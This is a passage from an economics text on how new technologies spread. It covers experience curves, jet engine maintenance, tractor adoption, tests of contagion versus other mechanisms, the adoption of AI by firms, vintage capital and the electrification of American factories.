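where C(n) is the cost of the nth unit. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies cost by 2^(−β), which is 0.8 when β is 0.322. If the first airframe takes 100,000 hours of labor, the second takes 80,000, the fourth 64,000, the hundredth about 22,700 and the thousandth about 10,800. As Lapré notes in *Inside the Learning Curve*, the logarithm of cost falls in a straight line against the logarithm of cumulative output.

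Cost falls with cumulative output, not with time. A factory that builds 100 airframes a year doubles its cumulative output in its second year, but the next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

It is hard to be sure that experience causes the decline in costs. If cumulative output grows by 30 percent a year and cheaper materials cut costs by 10 percent a year, costs fall by 21 percent each time cumulative output doubles. That is almost exactly an 80 percent learning curve, even if nobody has learned anything. The cause matters to a government considering subsidies for early purchases, because extra sales lower later costs only if experience is responsible. Better evidence comes from the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, where output per hour of labor rose by about 2 percent a year for 15 years without any change in plant or production techniques.

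### What users learn

Rosenberg used the term "learning by using" for improvements that depend on running a machine rather than making it. In *Learning by using* (1983), he argued that economists had overlooked this kind of learning. His main example was jet engine maintenance. Maintenance made up about 30 percent of the direct cost of operating an aircraft, and nobody could know in advance how long a new type of engine would last.

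At first, airlines overhauled jet engines after a fixed number of hours, based on their experience with piston engines. They could extend the interval by only 200 hours at a time, after testing several engines. But jet engines turned out to be much more durable than piston engines, so mechanics were taking apart engines that had nothing wrong with them. Airlines eventually gave up fixed overhauls and used inspections to decide when an engine needed work. Maintenance costs for one widely used engine, the Pratt & Whitney JT3D, rose in its first year because parts wore out too quickly at high temperatures. They then fell to about 30 percent of their initial level over a decade.

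Some of this saving came from better engines. Once airlines began repairing engines only when necessary, they could see which parts failed first, and manufacturers redesigned those parts. An airline that bought jets late could therefore start with sturdier engines and a cheaper maintenance routine that earlier users had helped to develop.

As it was redesigned, the Douglas DC-8 grew from 123 seats to as many as 251, and its energy cost per seat-mile fell by more than half. Lengthening the fuselage was simple, but it was useful only because more powerful engines and modified wings could lift the extra load. Manufacturers also built jets smaller than the first ones for other markets, which allowed airlines to offer jet service to more passengers.

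### How adoption lowers the price

An experience curve can be added to the probit model. In the earlier example, the break-even point fell by 10 percent a year (λ = 0.1), the shape of the size distribution was γ = 2, and the 10–90 time was 22 years. Now suppose that the break-even point also falls with the machine's cost, and that this cost follows an experience curve. If each adopter buys one machine, cumulative sales are proportional to the share of users, D, and

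ln(D/(1 − D)) = constant + γλt + γβ ln D.

The last term is the feedback from adoption to cost. With an eighty percent experience curve, this feedback shortens the 10–90 time to 15 years. It also makes the diffusion curve lopsided, with adoption taking 5.8 years to go from 10 to 50 percent and 9.1 years to go from 50 to 90. Cumulative sales grow fivefold in the first period but less than double in the second, so experience lowers the cost much less in the second period.

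The feedback is stronger if firms are more alike, because a given price cut then brings in more of them. With γ = 4, the product γβ is 1.29, so at low levels of adoption a 1 percent rise in cumulative sales makes the machine worthwhile for about 1.3 percent more firms. A large enough batch of early orders can set off adoption by most of the industry, while without those orders the price may stay too high for almost anyone. Governments sometimes place such orders. In the United States, airmail contracts supported airlines when passenger fares alone could hardly do so, and Boeing based the 247 on a twin-engine bomber it had built for a military competition.

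Adoption can also lower the other costs of switching. In a model that Stokey (2018) describes in *Technology Diffusion*, each firm pays a one-time cost to adopt, and this cost falls as more firms adopt. Later adopters can learn from earlier ones, perhaps by hiring away their workers. The falling cost speeds up later adoption, but it can delay the first adoptions, because firms that expect it to keep falling may wait.

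### Suppliers' capacity and prices

Even if buyers are ready, manufacturers may not be able to make enough. Metcalfe considers the capacity to supply an innovation as important as demand for it, and limited capacity alone can produce an S-shaped curve.

In a simple example, a new material costs $60 a ton to make. Every potential buyer knows about it, but some value it more than others. Nobody buys at $100 a ton, and each $4 cut in the price adds 10,000 tons to yearly demand, so buyers would take 100,000 tons a year at $60. Producers sell all they can make, at the price buyers will pay for that amount. They put all their profits into new plant, which costs $100 per ton of yearly capacity.

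When output is 10,000 tons, the price is $96 and the profit of $36 a ton pays for 36 percent more capacity a year. At 90,000 tons, the price is $64 and capacity grows by only 4 percent a year. Output follows a logistic curve with a slope of 0.4 and a 10–90 time of 11 years. If producers could borrow enough to expand twice as fast, the 10–90 time would be five and a half years. The price drops by a third as output grows from 10,000 to 90,000 tons, even though the production cost never changes, so a falling price doesn't prove there is an experience curve.

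A supplier without competitors may also choose to sell slowly. Suppose a machine costs $20,000 to make and is worth $100,000 to each of ten large firms and $40,000 to each of 90 small ones. The supplier could charge $40,000 and sell to everyone at once, for a profit of $2 million. It would earn more by charging the large firms $100,000 and cutting the price to $40,000 a year later, for a profit worth about $2.5 million today at 5 percent interest. With many sizes of firm, the supplier could lower the price in steps over several years, and diffusion would be gradual.

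But this works only if the large firms don't expect the price cut. If they do, they will pay no more than about $43,000 in the first year, and the supplier earns slightly more by selling to everyone at $40,000 immediately. A supplier on an experience curve has another reason to start with a low price, since early sales reduce its later costs.

Buyers can also have market power. Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, compared several market structures and found that adoption is slowest under a joint venture. He also showed that adoption dates can spread out even without strategic behavior, as they do in Reinganum's model.

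### Were farmers slow to buy tractors?

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors slowly replaced most of them. Adjusted for inflation, the average tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers bought far fewer in the 1920s. Sally Clarke calculated the farm size at which buying a tractor broke even in the Corn Belt and found that only about half the farms above that size had one in 1929.

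Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers were not slow to adopt tractors. In their model, farmers can rent tractors, horses and land by the season, so a small farm faces no disadvantage. Each year farmers choose the cheapest combination of machines, animals and labor. The model leaves out ignorance, credit limits and switching costs.

Two trends explain most of the delay in this model. First, the quality of the average new tractor more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, according to estimates that used the prices of different models to value each feature. Second, farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses required more labor than tractors, so higher wages made horses more expensive to use.

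With actual prices, wages and quality, the model closely follows the number of tractors from 1910 to 1960. If wages stay at their 1910 level, it predicts about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s. If quality stays at its 1910 level, it predicts far too few, especially after 1940.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of the model's parameters to match the value of tractors relative to farm output in 1910 and 1960, and estimated others from the actual mix of tractors and horses. They also averaged prices over five years, partly to make up for leaving out adjustment costs. The model is less accurate for horses, which disappear too quickly after 1940. Farm employment is a more independent check, and the correlation there between the model and the data is 0.73. The study shows that wages and quality could have produced the delay without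 other obstacles, but it doesn't rule those obstacles out.

A single measure of quality also misses how much a machine's usefulness varies between farms. Early tractors sat too low to drive through growing corn without crushing it (Gross 2017, *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*). A 1922 study estimated that they could do 77 percent of the field work for common grains but only 38 percent for row crops such as corn. A corn farmer who bought one still had to keep horses for the rest of the work.

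International Harvester solved the problem with the Farmall, a tractor with high clearance and adjustable wheels, which went on sale in 1925. Competitors copied it, and such general-purpose models made up more than 85 percent of the major manufacturers' output between 1933 and 1940.

Gross compared about a thousand Midwestern counties. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each additional percentage point of farmland in wheat, but the increase was unrelated to the share in corn. In the 1930s the pattern reversed. These results held after he controlled for farm size, credit conditions, local wages and other factors. The ages of the tractors in use in 1940 also fit this pattern. Farms with tractors in wheat counties were much more likely to have one built before 1930, while those in corn counties tended to have recent models.

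The early tractor was of some use to corn farmers, however, because it could plow. In Iowa, 29 percent of farms already had a tractor in 1930, slightly more than in the Midwest as a whole. Some of these were Farmalls, but manufacturers were still making mostly the older type. The general-purpose tractor let farmers give up horses, and by 1940 Iowa's share had reached 55 percent.

Gross estimates that if tractors had spread as fast through corn country as through wheat country, the share of Midwestern farms with a tractor in 1930 would have been 6.6 percentage points, or about a quarter, higher. The labor saved would have equaled about 10 percent of the region's hired farm labor. By 1940 the difference would have mostly disappeared.

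On this account, manufacturers caused more of the delay than farmers did. International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the general-purpose tractor in 1921, and only special funds from the company's president kept the project going. Ford, then the leading tractor maker, had no such project. Gross argues that manufacturers tend to design for narrow uses first because this is cheaper and suitable attachments already exist. They also invest too little in general-purpose machines because other firms, such as attachment makers, receive part of the benefit.

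Improvements to the tractor did not persuade farmers everywhere to buy one. In the sharecropping states of the South, fewer than 5 percent of farms had a tractor in 1940. Planters there needed many workers to pick cotton by hand and secured them with year-long contracts, so a machine that saved labor in spring was of little use. Growers in Texas and Oklahoma could hire migrant pickers and adopted the same tractors much sooner.

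### When the old technology improves too

A new technology's advantage also depends on how quickly the old one improves. In the probit example, the break-even point falls 10 percent a year and the 10–90 time is 22 years. If improvements in the old method slow that fall to 7 percent a year, the 10–90 time rises to 31 years. The *sailing-ship effect* is the idea that competition from a new technology prompts such improvements, as competition from steamships supposedly did for sailing ships. Metcalfe thinks every study of diffusion should allow for it.

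Ordinary progress in an old technology can be mistaken for a response to competition from a new one. Operating costs for new four-engine piston airliners fell from 3.22 cents per seat-mile in 1940 to 1.80 cents in 1953. The first jet airliner entered service only in 1952, so competition from jets in service can explain little of this fall. Rosenberg and colleagues observe that specialized manufacturers are good at refining their own product but rarely invent its successor. Makers of steam locomotives, for example, showed no interest in diesels. Such firms would probably keep improving the old technology even without competition from a new one.

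The old technology can also appear to improve because it survives only where it works best. If sailing ships earn 10 percent on long routes and 4 percent on short ones, and steamships take over the short routes, the average return on sailing ships rises even though no ship has changed.

Finally, the old technology may become cheaper as demand for it falls. Olmstead and Rhode argued that changes in horse prices somewhat delayed the adoption of tractors. But when Manuelli and Seshadri held horse prices at their 1910 level, the predicted number of tractors hardly changed, because the price of the animal was a small part of the cost of working with horses.

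## Telling the mechanisms apart from data

Chance meetings, falling prices, competition and deliberate waiting can all produce S-shaped curves, and by eye the curves are often indistinguishable. Young (2009), in *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations*, asked what their finer shape can still reveal. One of Young's examples compares a Bass curve, with p = 0.0025 and q = 0.75, to a curve that starts at 1 percent and follows

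dP/dt = P^1.2(1 − P).

If time is measured in years, adoption takes 5.8 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent on the Bass curve and 5.3 years on the other. Dividing new adoption by P(1 − P) reveals the difference between the curves. As adoption rises from 1 to 90 percent, this ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.75 on the Bass curve but rises from 0.40 to 0.98 on the other.

The ratio is the slope of the log-odds line, which Griliches took to be constant. Young showed that some mechanisms restrict how either this slope or the pace of new adoption can change over time, even if people differ in ways the researcher can't observe.

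### What each mechanism implies for the curve

If people delay only because they are slow to act, and each person has a constant hazard rate, new adoption declines from the start, because the pool of non-users shrinks and the quickest people leave it first. For example, if half the population has a hazard rate of 50 percent a year and the other half 5 percent, adoption starts at 27.5 percent of the population a year and drops to 4 percent a year after five years. No mix of constant hazard rates can produce an S-curve, so any period of acceleration rules out this explanation.

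Under contagion, each person has a hazard rate of p + qP, as in the Bass model, but p and q can differ from person to person. The ratio is then

(dP/dt)/(P(1 − P)) = q̄ + p̄/P,

where q̄ and p̄ are averages among the people who have not yet adopted. The last term shrinks as P grows, and the people who are easiest to persuade leave the pool. Young proves that the ratio must fall whatever the mix of p and q, as long as outside sources reach somebody. (In the plain logistic model, which has no outside source, it is constant.) It follows that new adoption can't speed up once half the population has adopted.

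In a threshold model, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter helped to develop in the 1970s, people adopt once the share of users reaches a personal minimum. Let F(P) be the share of people whose threshold is P or lower, and let h be the hazard rate of those who are ready to adopt. Then

dP/dt = h(F(P) − P).

New adoption grows at the rate h(f(P) − 1), where f is the density of thresholds, or the number of people each additional user makes ready to adopt. If thresholds become more common as P rises from zero, each new user makes more people ready than the last, so new adoption either slows at first or grows faster than exponentially. If thresholds are normally distributed around 10 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the growth rate of new adoption doubles between the start and 10 percent adoption.

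Diffusion can also stall in this model. With thresholds centered on 50 percent and a standard deviation of 50 points, 84 percent of people would adopt if everyone else had. But adoption stops at 50 percent, because everyone who hasn't adopted by then has a higher threshold.

In Young's model of social learning, people look at how well the technology has worked for its users. For example, a farmer might need to gain $10 an acre to make switching worthwhile, but expect only $5 and hold this belief as firmly as if it came from six harvests. If the true average gain is $15, about six results from other farms will raise the farmer's estimate to $10. Farmers need more results if they start out more pessimistic, hold their beliefs more firmly or have less to gain, and collecting those results takes longer if they know fewer users.

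The farmer's decision thus depends on all the results that users have produced so far, not on how many users there are now. Writing E for this accumulated experience (the area under the adoption curve to date), Young's equation becomes

dP/dt = h(F(E) − P).

At first, only optimists adopt. New adoption then slows because fewer optimists remain and the early adopters have not yet produced many results to persuade anyone else. It may pick up later, possibly faster than exponentially.

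Young's tests can't rule out a probit model, because a probit model can reproduce any rising adoption curve. So although a curve can be evidence against contagion, it can't establish that people learned from each other.

### The test on hybrid corn

Young illustrated the approach with Ryan and Gross's survey of Iowa farmers. Figures in Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* allow a rough version. About 10 percent of the farmers had adopted hybrid corn by 1933 and 40 percent by 1936, and by 1941 all but two of 259 had. The log-odds rose by an average of 0.60 a year from 1933 to 1936 and by 1.05 a year from 1936 to 1941, but contagion with fixed rates implies that this slope should fall. The slope would still have risen, to 0.72, if ten farmers had held out in 1941 instead of two.

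But the rates may not have been fixed. The 1936 drought made hybrids look much better, so a neighbor who grew them was probably more persuasive in 1937 than in 1934. Contagion that strengthened over time could produce the rising slope.

The test also assumes that everyone mixes with everyone else. In the earlier example, two equal regions start six years apart. If the technology spread purely by contagion within each region, the pooled ratio would start near 1, fall to 0.18 when half the combined population had adopted, and then rise back towards 1. A researcher who saw only the second half of the pooled data would wrongly reject contagion. Young's equations assume a large population with random encounters, and Young notes that diffusion through a fixed social network is considerably more complicated.

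Social learning has its own difficulty with corn, because the model predicts an initial slowdown and Griliches found strong early acceleration. Young replies that farmers see results only once a year, at harvest. All the optimists can plant in the same spring, and a larger group may follow after seeing their crop, so adoption need not slow down at first. This is reasonable, but it means the model's prediction about the start of the curve doesn't apply to annual crops.

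Young describes the method as a way to judge which explanations are more plausible when only totals are available, and says it is no substitute for good data on individuals. The totals also have to be accurate. If two out of a hundred potential adopters have adopted, one more raises the proportion of adopters by half.

### Doctors and tetracycline

A researcher with data on individuals can check whether people adopt sooner once their own contacts have adopted. James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel did this for tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in the United States in late 1953. They used pharmacy records to find when each of 125 doctors in four Midwestern cities first prescribed it. They also asked the doctors which colleagues they turned to for advice, discussed cases with and saw socially.

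*Medical Innovation* (1966) reported that doctors whom many colleagues named as contacts adopted a new drug earlier. Adoption among these well-connected doctors accelerated like a chain reaction, while adoption among isolated doctors was closer to the pure-delay curve. In the early months, doctors who consulted each other also tended to adopt at about the same time. The study became a standard example of contagion.

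Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien reanalyzed the data on doctors' adoption of tetracycline in *Medical Innovation Revisited* (2001). They argued that doctors had little reason to wait for colleagues' reassurance, because tetracycline was closely related to antibiotics they already prescribed. Drug companies were also promoting it aggressively. When Van den Bulte and Lilien collected data on this advertising and added it to a model of each doctor's hazard rate, the contagion effect disappeared.

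If a model omits advertising, its estimate of colleagues' influence can include the effect of advertising. If a campaign leads many doctors to adopt over several months, those who adopt later will have more colleagues who already prescribe the drug, even if nobody has discussed it. The reanalysis removes the main support for contagion in this case, but it doesn't prove that the doctors ignored each other. Advertising and colleagues' use built up over the same few months, so their effects are hard to separate with only 125 doctors.

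Van den Bulte later found contagion for a different drug. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion* (2011), Raghuram Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Thomas Valente studied a new treatment for a serious chronic disease. Doctors were more likely to prescribe it if their contacts did, even after the researchers controlled for companies' marketing and for changes that affected all doctors at once. The two results are compatible if doctors consult colleagues mainly about drugs whose risks they are unsure of.

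### Four effects in British engineering

Karshenas and Stoneman tried to test several mechanisms at once, using the dates at which British engineering plants adopted computer-controlled machine tools between 1968 and 1980. They distinguished four effects:

- A *rank effect* means that plants gain different amounts from adopting because of characteristics such as size, as in the probit model.
- A *stock effect* means that each adoption reduces what the next adopter gains, as in Reinganum's model.
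- An *order effect* means that early adopters gain more than later ones, perhaps because they get the best sites or the scarce skilled workers.
- An *epidemic effect* means that plants learn from the growing number of users.

Each effect changes the hazard rate differently. A rank effect makes the rate depend on the plant's characteristics. A stock effect makes it fall as the number of users grows. An order effect raises it when a plant expects many others to adopt soon, which gives the plant a reason to adopt before them. An epidemic effect makes the rate rise over time even after controlling for all the other factors.

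Karshenas and Stoneman found support for rank effects, mainly because larger plants adopted earlier. They found none for the stock effect, which predicts that plants are less likely to adopt when there are more users. Plants were in fact more likely to adopt. The evidence for an order effect was weak. When they treated engineering as a single industry, the estimate had the predicted sign for 85 percent of plants. When they divided it into nine narrower industries, whose plants were more likely to compete with each other, the estimate had the wrong sign for about 70 percent.

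The hazard rate rose steeply with time. In the single-industry version, an otherwise unchanged plant was about seven times as likely to adopt in the eighth year as in the fourth. Karshenas and Stoneman consider this strong evidence of learning from users. They point out that unmeasured differences between plants should make the hazard rate appear to fall, because the plants most likely to adopt do so first and leave the sample.

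That argument covers differences that stay the same over time, but not unmeasured changes. The machines' controls may have improved, or trained programmers may have become easier to hire. The study includes the price of the machines but not their quality, and Karshenas and Stoneman call the lack of such supply-side factors their major omission. The epidemic effect is therefore everything outside their variables that made adoption more likely over time. Learning may be a large part of it, but they did not observe which plants were in contact or what information passed between them.

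### Influence or resemblance?

Knowing who is connected to whom isn't enough to tell the mechanisms apart either. Suppose two neighboring farmers buy the same machine a month apart. One may have persuaded the other, but they may also have similar soil and farms, or the same dealer may have visited both. People also often choose friends who are like themselves, a tendency sociologists call *homophily*, so friends would make similar choices even if they never discussed them.

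The economist Charles Manski described a related difficulty, the *reflection problem*, in a 1993 article. If people in groups with many users are more likely to adopt, the group may be influencing its members, or the members may all have had reason to adopt anyway. A researcher can't tell which without further information, because the group's average is made up of its members' own choices and moves with them, as a mirror image moves with the person in front of it.

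An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who receives information about a technology. *Social Networks and the Decision to Insure* (2015), by Jing Cai, Alain de Janvry and Elisabeth Sadoulet, studied rice farmers in China who were offered weather insurance, a random subset of whom were invited to detailed information sessions. Among farmers who did not receive this training, those with more trained friends were more likely to buy the insurance. One additional trained friend had the same effect as a 15 percent cut in the premium. Since chance determined which friends received training, resemblance between friends can't explain the difference.

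Cai and her colleagues also varied what farmers found out about other people's purchases, which let them separate learning from copying. They concluded that friends mattered because they passed on knowledge about insurance, not because farmers copied their friends' decisions to buy.

For *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Lori Beaman, Ariel BenYishay, Jeremy Magruder and Ahmed Mushfiq Mobarak trained two farmers in each of 200 Malawian villages to use pit planting, a way of growing maize in shallow holes that hold water. They randomly assigned each village a method for choosing the two farmers. The technique spread further when the trained farmers were central in the village's social network. The results fit a threshold model in which many farmers need to hear from more than one person before they adopt, so diffusion can stall if the trained farmers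 have few contacts in common.

These experiments show that people learn from each other, but not how much of an ordinary diffusion curve this learning explains. The researchers deliberately created differences in knowledge, and such differences may be smaller among large companies that all read the same trade press.

### Contagion in the adoption of AI

Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemic effects in the diffusion of emerging digital technologies*, looked for contagion in the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They collected text from 1.1 million company websites in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and trained a language model to identify firms with substantial AI expertise. A firm counted as an adopter if its site described, for example, AI products, staff or internal uses. Only 1.5 percent of firms qualified. For 380,805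 of the firms, they also mapped hyperlinks between websites as a sign of business relationships.

Firms were more likely to be adopters if AI was common in their region or industry, if more of their links led to firms with AI expertise, and if they had many links within the network of such firms and their partners. On average, a firm was about 2 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI when the AI share in the rest of its industry was 10 points higher, which is a large difference given how few firms had adopted. Two-way links were associated with adoption when they led to firms with real expertise, but not when the other firm only mentioned AI in passing. Distance did not noticeably weaken the association with links to expert firms.

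The results are consistent with firms learning from knowledgeable partners, but other explanations fit too. The data come from a single point in time, so they don't show whether a firm adopted AI because of its partners or found those partners after adopting it. Dahlke and colleagues themselves raise the possibility of homophily, the tendency of similar firms to form links with each other. Regions and industries with many AI users probably also have more engineers and more problems that AI can solve, which is a case of the reflection problem. The analysis controls for firm size, age, innovativeness and broad differences between regions and sectors, and the main results held when the information technology sector was left out. The association between adoption and position in the AI network may also be partly built into the measure, because that network includes adopters' links to firms that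 have no AI expertise.

Garbers and Gregory (2026), in *The Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence Across Firms*, estimate that the share of European firms active in AI rose from 1 percent in 2016 to 12 percent in 2024, accelerating markedly after 2022. Adopters tended to be larger, younger and more knowledge-intensive. Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues (2026), in *Who Adopts AI?*, likewise find that size and digital infrastructure predict adoption among Danish firms. These are rank effects in Karshenas and Stoneman's sense, and they don't show whether firms also learned from each other.

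Young's tests are hard to apply to these figures. Generative AI tools became widely available around the end of 2022, so from then on firms were deciding whether to adopt a different product. An acceleration in adoption after that date could come from the new tools, contagion or both.

The measured share also depends heavily on the survey question. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites a finding that 7 percent of American firms report using AI to produce goods or services, but 17 percent report using it in any business function. The difference in log-odds is about 1.0, which equals three years of diffusion at the average pace in Garbers and Gregory's European data (0.33 a year). A change in survey wording could therefore look like a burst of adoption.

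Newer experiments have studied social influence on parents rather than firms. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* reports that parents' demand for unrestricted AI learning tools for teenagers rose with the share of other teenagers using them. Social forces raised parents' willingness to pay by more than 60 percent. Information about possible harms lowered their opinion of the tools and increased support for a ban, but it did not reduce their own demand. This looks more like a threshold model driven by the fear of falling behind than like social learning, in which a lower opinion of a technology should reduce demand for it.

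## Old equipment and the electrification of factories

A firm can know about a new machine, be sure that it works, and still have good reason to keep its old one. It has already paid for the old machine and would have to pay for the new one. In *Productivity and Technical Change* (1960), the economist W. E. G. Salter worked out how long it makes sense to keep the old machine. He treated an industry's equipment as *vintages*, or generations, each with the technology of its time built into it.

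### When to scrap a machine that still works

Under Salter's rule, a machine should stay in use as long as its running cost per unit of output is below the full cost of producing a unit with a new machine. Running cost covers labor, materials, energy and repairs. Full cost adds interest and depreciation on the purchase price. The price the firm paid for the old machine doesn't matter, because scrapping it won't bring that money back.

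Suppose a new machine costs $100,000 and makes 10,000 units a year. Interest and depreciation come to $15,000 a year, or $1.50 a unit, and the running cost is $4.00 a unit, so the full cost is $5.50. A seven-year-old machine makes the same number of units at a running cost of $5.00 each. Replacing it would save $10,000 a year in running costs but add $15,000 in capital costs, so the owner keeps the old machine. A new company would buy the new machine, because the old design, at the same purchase price, would cost $6.50 a unit. Both firms have chosen correctly, although researchers surveying them would count the new company as an adopter and the existing one as a laggard.

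If the full cost of producing with the newest machine falls by 3 percent a year, it will drop below $5.00 in about three years, and the owner will then replace the old machine. More generally, let c be a machine's running cost per unit, k the capital cost per unit when it was new, and g the yearly rate at which both costs fall for newer machines. The firm scraps the machine at the age T at which

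c = (c + k)exp(−gT), so T = ln(1 + k/c)/g.

In the example, T is 10.6 years. If capital cost as much per unit as running the machine, T would be 23 years. Equipment therefore stays in use longest in industries that need a lot of capital.

The rule needs an adjustment if the old machine has a resale value, since an owner who keeps it gives up that money. But resale values can collapse once something better is on sale. Charles Babbage gave an early example in *On the duration of machinery*. A net-making machine that had cost £1,200 sold for £60 a few years later, still in good repair, because newer machines were so much better. The buyer had almost no capital cost to recover and could run it profitably even if prices for its output were too low to justify building another.

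### The replacement rate as a speed limit

Suppose that firms replace a fraction δ of their capacity each year as it wears out, and that total capacity grows at a rate n. They therefore buy new equipment equal to δ + n of existing capacity every year. If a share A of those purchases uses the new technology, the technology's share P of all capacity changes according to

dP/dt = (δ + n)(A − P).

Even if every purchase uses the new technology from the start, so that A is 1, the 10–90 time is ln(9)/(δ + n). With 5 percent replacement a year and no growth, that is 44 years. If the industry also grows by 5 percent a year, it is 22 years. A growing industry can therefore change over faster without scrapping equipment early.

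When A is 1, the curve is steepest at the start, as in Young's pure-delay case. It becomes S-shaped if A rises gradually, for any of the reasons in the earlier models. If A rises steadily, P lags A by about 1/(δ + n) years, or ten years when replacement and growth add up to 10 percent a year. Researchers who look only at installed equipment can therefore mistake slow replacement for slow decisions to adopt.

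Firms can exceed this limit by scrapping equipment before it wears out. Under Salter's rule, this is worthwhile when the full cost of production with a new technology is lower than the running cost of existing machines. Such a technology can spread as fast as suppliers can deliver it.

### Parts that fit only each other

In 1955 the economist Marvin Frankel pointed out that equipment often works as a system, so a firm can't modernize one part without replacing the others. For example, a mill might have a steam engine worth $100,000, shafts worth $100,000 and machines worth $150,000. A new system would cost $400,000 and save $40,000 a year in running costs. As before, we assume the yearly capital cost is 15 percent of the price.

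When the engine wears out, the owner can replace it for $15,000 a year and keep paying the extra $40,000 in running costs. The total of $55,000 is less than the $60,000 a year that the new system would cost, so the owner buys another steam engine. The calculation is the same when the shafts wear out. The new system becomes cheaper only when the machines need replacing. If it saved $35,000 a year instead of $40,000, the owner would never switch as long as the parts wore out one at a time. A company building its first mill would choose the new system in either case, because the extra cost of the new equipment would be less than the savings in running costs.

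Frankel used this argument to explain how a country that industrialized early can fall behind newer competitors even if its managers make no mistakes.

Skills can similarly keep people using old technologies. In a 1991 model by V. V. Chari and Hugo Hopenhayn, experience with one vintage of a technology is of no use with the next, and experts make the beginners who work beside them more productive. Suppose a beginner in an old method earns $40,000 a year in the first half of a career and $55,000 in the second. In a new method, with hardly any experts to learn from, a beginner earns $25,000 and later $65,000. Many beginners will still train in the old method, although everyone knows that a better one exists. If very few choose the new method, its future experts will be scarce and well paid, which attracts some entrants. In this model, therefore, a technology's use peaks some time after it appears.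 When new technologies arrive faster, workers shift towards the more recent ones.

### Three ways to run a factory on electricity

The replacement of steam power by electric motors in American factories is the standard example of existing equipment holding back a new technology. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from engineers' reports of the time.

In a typical factory of about 1880, a steam engine or water wheel turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Other belts carried power between floors through holes that could also let a fire spread. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole plant. By various estimates, turning the shafts took between a third and three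 quarters of the engine's power.

From the 1880s, some factories replaced the engine that turned their line shafts with an electric motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. A factory no longer had to stand beside a river to use water power, and a small workshop could avoid the expense of a small, inefficient steam engine. But the building, the rows of machines and the friction in the shafts stayed the same. Some older plants kept line shaft drive until the 1960s.

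In the 1890s, engineers began to use group drive, in which machines were divided into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in some 40 shops. A manager could now shut down one department without stopping the others, and put machines for related operations in the same shop. Buildings could also take new shapes. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building. Driving the machines in those wings by belts from a central shaft would have been very awkward.

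Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, but fuel made up only about half a percent to 3 percent of the cost of production, so the saving was at most three quarters of a percent of that cost. *How They Won the Market*, a history of the competition between electric motors and steam engines, likewise concludes that electricity could hardly compete on energy costs where steam was established. It had to offer something that steam could not easily provide.

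Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, removed the shafts altogether. Roofs no longer had to carry them, so buildings could be lighter, and cranes could move materials through the space overhead. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work. The U.S. Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area. Workers had better light and less airborne grease, and they could control a machine's speed more precisely. Unit drive also used less energy than group drive, but it needed five to seven times as much motor capacity because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load.

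In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Satisfied customers were probably more likely to report, so the average gain may have been smaller. Even a 5 percent gain in output would have been worth far more than the fuel.

Firms could not get all these benefits just by buying motors. Toolmakers had designed their machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 percent of their product line to unit drive. An engineer at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on the three systems, so Devine inferred from trade debates, machine design and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became predominant only in the 1920s.

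### The census record

The census did count horsepower. Devine compiled the figures below in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, except for the last column, which shows a hypothetical share.

| Year | Steam engines driving machines directly (million hp) | Electric motors (million hp) | All drive (million hp) | Electric share | Share if all growth after 1899 had been electric |
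|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 5% | 5% |
| 1909 | 12.0 | 4.6 | 18.6 | 25% | 49% |
| 1919 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 29.4 | 53% | 68% |
| 1929 | 6.9 | 33.8 | 43.2 | 78% | 78% |

Between 1899 and 1929, the log-odds of the electric share rose by an average of 0.14 a year. At that rate, the share would take about 31 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. It actually took longer, since the share passed 10 percent around 1903 and was still at 86 percent in 1939.

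Horsepower figures overstate how many machines had switched, because unit drive needs more spare capacity. Suppose a factory runs 80 machines from shared shafts, with one horsepower of capacity per machine, and 20 machines from their own six-horsepower motors. The individual motors make up 60 percent of the factory's horsepower but drive only 20 percent of its machines. Some of the rise in the 1920s therefore came from factories that already had electricity and moved from group to unit drive. But factories were also giving up steam, since direct steam capacity fell by 40 percent in a decade when manufacturing output grew by more than half.

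The last column is a rough test of how much old equipment can explain. It assumes that factories kept every steam engine and water wheel they had in 1899 and met all growth with electric motors. In that case, electricity's share would have reached 49 percent by 1909, twice the actual figure. The actual share was lower because factories went on buying steam engines, adding about 4 million horsepower of direct steam drive in that decade, almost as much as in electric motors.

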